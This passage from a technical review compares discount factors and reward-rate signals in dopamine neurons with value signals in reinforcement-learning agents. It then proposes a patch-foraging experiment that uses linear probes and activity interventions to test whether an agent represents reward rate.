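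The discount factor averaged 0.56 per second across neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Neurons within one standard deviation of the average have horizons of roughly 1 to 4 seconds. Exponential curves fitted the responses better than hyperbolic ones, so hyperbolic choices in a whole animal could come from combining many exponential neurons, as in Fedus and colleagues' network. An earlier study found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons. The experimenters suggest that the earlier result arose because that study used unannounced rewards, which tend to produce especially large responses, to measure the response at zero delay.

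The second task used a virtual corridor that moved past the mouse at constant speed and ended in a reward after 7.35 seconds. Of 90 neurons from 13 mice, 53 increased their firing significantly on the approach, 32 decreased it and 5 did neither. A spread of discount factors can explain this. In continuous time, with no reward yet, the temporal-difference error is

δ(t) = dV/dt + V ln γ.

The first term is positive because value rises as the reward gets closer. The second is negative because ln γ is below zero. The first term dominates when γ is high, so the error grows, and the second dominates when γ is low, so the error falls. The experimenters fitted one rising value curve for all neurons and a separate discount factor, gain and baseline for each neuron. The discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

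For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks on the same day, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45. This suggests that a neuron's discount factor, or at least its rank among other neurons, is partly a stable property of the cell. Noise in either estimate would lower the correlation.

The experimenters could also decode when the mice expected a reward. From the estimated discount factors, they built a matrix of each neuron's weighting of each future moment. Applying an approximate inverse of this matrix to the neurons' cue responses gives the expected reward at each moment. They estimated the matrix from half the trials and decoded the other half. For all four odours, the decoded times were closer to the true delays than times decoded with the neurons' identities shuffled. A model with a single discount factor did worse for the three longer delays, but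 not for the 0.6-second one. Discount factors estimated in the corridor task also worked for the three longer delays but failed for the shortest.

Decoding the delay to the next reward is different from decoding a long-run reward rate. Even for a neuron with a discount factor one standard deviation above the average, a reward 20 seconds away keeps only about 0.5% of its weight, so these cue responses contain little information about later trials. The decoding method also assumes that value is zero just before the cue, but with a long horizon, that value would include the offset and wouldn't be zero.

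### Past and future horizons in three brain regions

In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024), Mohebi, Wei and colleagues used the sensor dLight to measure dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. For each part, they estimated one time horizon for past rewards and another for future rewards.

For past rewards, the experimenters used the port task described earlier, in which the dopamine response to the reward click is smaller when recent rewards have been plentiful. They computed running averages of past reward with time constants from 1 to 2,500 seconds and chose the one that best predicted this reduction. For future rewards, they trained five other rats with tones that predicted a possible pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, and measured how the dopamine response to the tone declined as the delay increased.

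| Region of the striatum | Horizon for past rewards | Horizon for future rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral | Shortest | Shortest |
| Dorsomedial | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Ventral | Longest | Longest |

The striatal regions ranked the same in how fast they discounted future rewards whether the curves were exponential or hyperbolic. When the rats weren't doing a task, dopamine also fluctuated fastest in the dorsolateral region and slowest in the ventral one. Evidence from other work is mixed. Mohebi and colleagues mention imaging studies that suggested especially fast discounting in the ventral striatum, the opposite of what they found.

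A third experiment shows how a large offset can hide differences between states. Three tones were followed by a pellet with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%, and on some trials a pellet came without a tone. Dopamine responses to the tones in the ventral striatum diverged slowly, and after 15 days dopamine still rose in response to the 0% tone. The experimenters reproduced this slow learning in a recurrent network with three groups of units, which learned values with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds.

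If all four kinds of trial are equally common and start about 26 seconds apart, the reward rate is about 0.02 pellets per second. For each time constant in the network, the table shows the resulting offset and the difference in value between the 75% and 0% tones when they start.

| Time constant (seconds) | Offset (pellets) | Difference between tones (pellets) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
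| 1,000 | 19.5 | 0.75 |

With the longest time constant, the tones change the value by only about 4% of the offset. A learner with a horizon this long expects many pellets after any tone, including the 0% one, so it takes longer to learn what each tone predicts. The time constants are model settings, not measurements from the three regions.

### Why the matching order matters

If a region had a long memory for rewards but a short horizon, its slow changes would be unlikely to come from discounted value, but no region showed this combination. The ventral striatum has both the longest memory and the longest horizon, so it is the most likely place to find either a slow average of past rewards or a value signal that resembles one.

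Mohebi and colleagues point out that standard theory doesn't require the two orders to match, because an agent's learning rate and discount factor are separate settings. They suggest that predicting further ahead may require more past data. For example, an animal can better predict its rewards over the next minute if it remembers several previous minutes.

Another explanation is the discounted critic that can't distinguish between states. As shown earlier, it keeps a running average with a step size of α(1−γ), so its memory lasts about 1/(α(1−γ)) steps, while its horizon is 1/(1−γ). If all three regions had the same α but different discount factors, the region with the longest horizon would also have the longest memory. With α = 0.1, each region's memory would be ten times as long as its horizon. This fits Mohebi and colleagues' observation that the past horizon can be longer than the future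 one in every region, though it doesn't establish that the striatum learns this way. The explanation also applies only to the part of value that a critic can't link to particular states.

The matching order therefore doesn't require a separate estimate of reward rate. The analysis of past rewards used the running average as a prediction of the next reward, so it couldn't show whether the brain uses that average for anything else.

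### Known and inferred discount factors

The designer of an artificial agent sets its discount factors, so they are known exactly, whereas estimates of a brain's discount factors depend on the model used. The two tasks with mice gave average discount factors of 0.56 and 0.42 per second, which correspond to horizons of 1.7 and 1.2 seconds. The samples overlapped but weren't identical, so the difference could come from the neurons, the tasks or the models.

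A small error in an estimated discount factor changes the horizon proportionally more when the horizon is long. Estimating 0.58 per second instead of 0.56 lengthens the horizon by about 6%, but estimating 0.92 instead of 0.90 lengthens it by 26%. The formulas for reward rate divide by differences between horizons, so they would be hard to apply to the neurons with the longest horizons, whose values would contain the most information about the rate.

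The analysis could also hide a steady reward-rate signal. The model for the corridor task gives each neuron its own baseline, which would absorb any constant contribution from the reward rate. In the rat experiments, the experimenters scaled each region's dopamine responses by its response to an unexpected pellet, because absolute brightness also depends on how much sensor the tissue contains and where the optical fibre sits. A researcher with an artificial network can read every value head directly and in the same units.

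None of these studies tested whether a reward-rate signal remains after accounting for all the value signals. The network studies measured performance and the accuracy of value estimates, but didn't look for an additional rate signal in the shared layers. Neither mouse task had rich and poor blocks, so there was no change in reward rate to detect. Reward rates did change in the port task, but the analysis didn't include a running average and values at several discount factors as separate predictors.

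The closest exceptions each lack part of the test. Reinke's and Schneckenreither's agents estimate a reward rate because they were designed to, so they don't show whether an ordinary agent would learn one. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues included value and reward rate in the same regression, but their value predictors covered little beyond the current trial. The block experiments found slow changes in dopamine release that the models used by Mohebi and colleagues don't explain. These changes could reflect reward rate, but a value signal with a long enough horizon could also produce them.

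## An experiment that combines the manipulations

Several manipulations together can separate all the signals that a probe for reward rate might pick up, but no single one can. The table gives predictions for five candidate signals. The baseline context gives a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. A switch, announced or unannounced, raises the reward to 2, and the deadline ends all reward. The agent has frozen weights and recognises a switch from the first reward after it. The change-of-state column instead uses the three-state loop and gives readings just before and just after the reward.

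| Signal | Baseline | Change of state | 10 steps after an unannounced switch | 69 steps before an announced switch | 69 steps before a deadline | γ changed to 0.9 | 1 added to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average (step size 0.01) | 1 | 0.99, then 1.01 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discounted value | 100 | 101, then 99 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 200 |
| Scaled value, (1−γ)V | 1 | 1.01, then 0.99 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
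| Centred value | 0 | 1, then −1 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-head estimate (γ = 0.9 and 0.99) | 1 | 0.999, then 1.000 | 2 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1 | 2 |

The running average and the centred value are measured against the current context. The last column applies once the average and the critic have had time to adjust. For the two-head estimate, changing γ means using a different pair of heads.

A linear probe can rescale whatever it reads, so only changes relative to the baseline matter. The announced switch and the deadline separate the running average from every quantity computed from value. The unannounced switch separates them only briefly, by how fast they change. Discounted value and scaled value differ only when γ changes. The two-head estimate stays within 0.06 of scaled value except when the state changes. Scaled value then moves by 0.02 and the two-head estimate by 0.001.

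Adding a constant to every reward identifies centred value, but doesn't separate reward rate from discounted value. The constant can also change how well an agent learns. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in their queuing task, and Q-learning without centring behaved very differently in the five versions. If the agent can end an episode early, a constant can change the best policy. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, adding 1 to every reward makes all routes equally good.

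### When to leave a patch

Patch foraging suits a combined experiment because of the marginal value theorem, the leaving rule Eric Charnov published in 1976. If a forager averages ρ per step over many visits, including travel, one more step in the patch raises that average only if its reward is above ρ, so the forager should leave when the next reward would fall below ρ.

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best visit length as the one that maximizes the total reward from a visit divided by the steps spent in the patch and travelling. For patches that yield separate harvests, *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* gives the rule as leaving when κr < ρh, where r is the latest harvest, κ is the fraction that remains for the next one, ρ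 is the average reward rate, and h is the time a harvest takes.

A discounted agent can use a scaled value in place of the reward rate, as in Lloyd and Dayan's model of lever pressing. If leaving now has discounted value L, taking one more reward r and then leaving has value r + γL, so the agent should leave when r is less than the scaled value (1−γ)L.

Behavioural evidence for either account is hard to interpret. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (Constantino and Daw, 2015), people harvested apples from virtual trees. *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* (Gabay and Apps, 2020) reports that a learning model based on the marginal value theorem fitted their choices better than a temporal-difference model did. That result favours an average-reward threshold over one particular value learner, but a discounted agent with a long horizon would have almost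 the same threshold.

### The task

In the proposed task, an artificial agent harvests trees. Each harvest takes one step and yields 10% less than the one before. Small, medium and large trees are equally common, and the next tree is either 5 or 20 steps away. With the starting rewards below, the reward rate can be 1 or 2 at either distance.

| Steps between trees | Reward rate | First harvest (small, medium, large) | Best number of harvests |
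|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.69, 2.25, 2.81 | 5, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.37, 4.49, 5.62 | 5, 8, 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.29, 4.38, 5.48 | 12, 15, 17 |
| 20 | 2 | 6.57, 8.76, 10.95 | 12, 15, 17 |

Doubling every reward doubles the reward rate but doesn't change the best visit lengths, because both sides of the leaving rule double. Distance isn't a proxy for reward rate either, since each distance occurs with both rates. The three tree sizes prevent the agent from counting to a fixed number. During training, starting rewards and distances should also take many values between those in the table, so that the agent can't memorise four thresholds.

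The researcher then also varies how long reward will last and how often the reward rate switches, both independently of the current reward rate. A countdown shows that 20, 100 or 500 steps remain before all reward ends. The reward rate switches between 1 and 2 without warning, with probability 0.001 per step in slow sessions and 0.01 in fast ones. A signal shows the agent which kind of session it is in.

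In *How the value of the environment controls persistence in visual search*, Traner, Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2021) crossed two variables, whether a target was rewarded with juice and how often targets in that scene were rewarded. Two monkeys finished searching sooner when the target was rewarded, but took longer in scenes where rewarded targets were common. For unrewarded targets, the average search lasted 0.63 seconds in scenes that never contained a rewarded target and 1.03 seconds in scenes where 75% of targets were rewarded. If rewarded targets had appeared only in high-reward scenes, the experiment could not have separated these opposite effects.

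The agent should receive its last reward and last action as inputs, as Wispinski and colleagues' agents did. The patches in their task and in Fonseca and colleagues' task darkened as the reward ran down. The trees here should have no such cue, so that the agent has to judge each tree from its harvests.

### Recording with a fixed policy

A free agent would change its behaviour as the deadline approached. With 20 steps left and the next tree 20 steps away, for example, leaving earns nothing. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) report in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* that people adjust too.

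In half of the training episodes, the environment should therefore end each visit after the number of harvests in the table and signal to the agent that it will do so. The critic then learns the value of this fixed schedule. After training, the researcher freezes the weights and records mainly from these episodes. A discounted agent loses little under this schedule, because at γ = 0.99 and without a deadline it would take at most one more harvest per tree. But an agent that can't choose when to leave may not maintain a rate estimate, so the researcher should also check the probe in free episodes.

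At every step, she should log:

- the activity of each layer, the critic's output, the action probabilities and the temporal-difference error;
- the reward, tree size, number of harvests so far and position on the way to the next tree;
- the current reward rate, the time remaining, the switch probability and the time since the last switch;
- running averages with several step sizes;
- the true discounted value, calculated from the known schedule.

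The probe's training data come from long episodes in which the reward rate stays constant and no countdown is running. Its test data come from the twelve combinations of reward rate, time remaining and switch probability. Gabay and Apps recommend blocks of fixed duration rather than a fixed number of patches, because a forager's own choices determine how many patches it visits. The free episodes should also have a fixed duration, long enough to allow for the agent staying too long at each tree.

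The researcher should also run the whole procedure on agents whose internal signals she already knows. One could have a built-in estimate of the reward rate, like the differential learners that Wan and colleagues designed, and another could have only a value signal. Sharkey and colleagues include such "model organisms" among the ways to validate claims about what parts of a network do.

### The analysis in order

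The planned correlation between value and reward rate is 0.99 in the training data, with a variance inflation factor of about 44, and about 0.36 in the test data, with a factor of about 1.15. The researcher should recalculate these figures from the logs before looking at any probe, and include the running averages and the latest reward in the calculation.

**Fit both variables jointly.** She applies the trained probe to the test data without refitting it, then explains its readings with

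reading = a + b₁ρ + b₂(1−γ)V + controls.

If the probe reads the current reward rate, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. If it reads value, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1. If the agent represents both, the ridge penalty will probably make the probe read a mixture of them. In that case, the experimenter can train a second probe on some of the test combinations and evaluate it on the rest.

The controls should include the number of harvests so far and a separate constant for each pairing of time remaining and switch probability. Without those constants, a clock signal could be mistaken for part of the value signal. Adding the constants raises the variance inflation factor for reward rate to at most about 3.8, still far below 44.

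To test the equation, she refits it with one combination left out and predicts the readings for that combination. A good one to leave out is a reward rate of 2 with 20 steps left in a fast session. Scaled value is then only 0.35, so the value explanation predicts a reading of 0.35 and the reward-rate explanation predicts 2. With a reward rate of 1 and 500 steps left, scaled value is 1.32, so value is higher in the context with the lower reward rate.

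For each combination of time remaining and switch probability, she measures how much the reading rises when the reward rate rises from 1 to 2, then compares these slopes across conditions.

| Session | Steps left | Slope if the probe reads value | Slope if it reads a running average | Slope if it reads the current context's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Slow | 100 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1 |
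| Slow | 20 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Fast | 500 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Fast | 100 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Fast | 20 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 1 |

The countdown lowers only the slope for value. With 500 steps left, frequent switching lowers the slopes for value and the running average about equally, so varying the switch probability alone would not separate them.

### Changing the activity

To find out whether the agent uses the signal that the probe reads, the researcher changes the activity during free episodes and watches when the agent leaves.

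Adding the same constant to the value of every action should have no effect. In the context with a reward rate of 1 and trees 5 steps apart, after eight harvests from a medium tree, the value of leaving is 97.89 and the value of harvesting once more and then leaving is 97.88. Adding 1,000 to both doesn't change which is larger. For the same reason, as Naik and colleagues point out, the offset doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

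If the agent values its time at its estimated reward rate, raising that estimate from 1 to 1.5 in the same context should make it take 2, 4 and 6 harvests from the three sizes of tree instead of 5, 8 and 10. After a real switch to a richer context, it would still take 5, 8 and 10, because the trees would be richer too.

A smaller change is safer because it keeps the activity closer to its normal range. Raising the estimate by 10% should shorten visits by about 0.9 harvests on average. If visit lengths have a standard deviation of 2 harvests, detecting this effect with 80% power takes about 77 visits with the change and 77 without it.

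In the agent that Wispinski and colleagues describe in detail, the activity of some memory units rose during a visit, and rose faster when the agent was about to leave early. In an example unit, the total rise from entry to exit was larger when the patches were further apart. They interpret this as a signal that builds up to a threshold, and mention earlier proposals that a running average of reward sets such a threshold. If the researcher's change increases this activity, the agent may leave early even though its rate estimate is the same, which could produce a misleading positive result. She should therefore remove any part of the change that predicts the number of harvests so far.

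The value of leaving is another possible confound, because raising it alone also makes a discounted agent leave earlier. The direction for the change should therefore come from the crossed data, where the value of leaving and the reward rate are only weakly related. The change should leave the critic's output unchanged, and a random change of the same size should have no comparable effect.

The closest existing experiment used a drug. *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging* (Le Heron, Kolling and colleagues, 2020) had people collect milk from fields whose yield ran down. Rich and poor farms contained the same three kinds of field in different proportions, so the quality of the current field and the average for the farm varied separately. In 39 young adults, field quality and farm average both affected leaving times, with no significant interaction. People stayed 8.0 seconds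 too long on average, but the reward rate at which they left differed between farms by 3.33, almost exactly the optimal 3.30.

In a second group, 29 older adults each did the task once on placebo and once on cabergoline, which stimulates one type of dopamine receptor. The drug had no significant overall effect on leaving times (p = 0.18), but it changed the effect of the farm (p = 0.023), mainly because people on cabergoline left the poor farm's fields earlier. It didn't significantly change the effect of field quality (p = 0.26). Le Heron and colleagues conclude that dopamine signals the opportunity cost of time rather than value itself.

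The result separates the current field from the alternatives. But the discounted value of leaving is also higher on the rich farm, so the drug could have changed that value rather than an estimate of reward rate. And if the drug had simply raised the estimate everywhere, people should have left earlier on both farms.

If changing an artificial agent's activity has no effect, the agent may not use a rate estimate to decide when to leave. But the probe may also have found a copy of the estimate that the policy doesn't use, or the recurrent network may have reversed the change within a few steps. The researcher can make a null result more informative by also testing a change that should work, such as lowering the agent's representation of the current tree's reward. If that makes the agent leave early and changing the rate signal does not, a general failure of the method is unlikely. Even then,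 the agent might have a rate estimate that it uses for something else.

### If only one manipulation is affordable

If an experiment uses only one manipulation, the best choice is an announced switch with all four combinations of current and upcoming reward rate. The correlation between value and the current rate is then 0.71. This is higher than the 0.44 for varied deadlines and 0.36 for two discount factors in the earlier examples, but low enough for one or two readings per condition to be decisive.

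The other manipulations have more serious drawbacks. A deadline gives the agent a reason to stop travelling, changing γ can't reveal whether a probe is reading scaled value, and an unannounced switch mostly shows how fast each signal adjusts.

An announced switch also allows a test of behaviour without an extra experiment. When a doubling of all rewards is 69 steps away, it adds about 50 to the values of both leaving and staying, so the difference between them hardly changes. The agent should keep leaving trees at the usual time until shortly before the switch, when it may try to arrive at a fresh tree just as the rewards double. If it leaves much earlier throughout the countdown, its threshold probably depends on total value rather than on the current reward rate.
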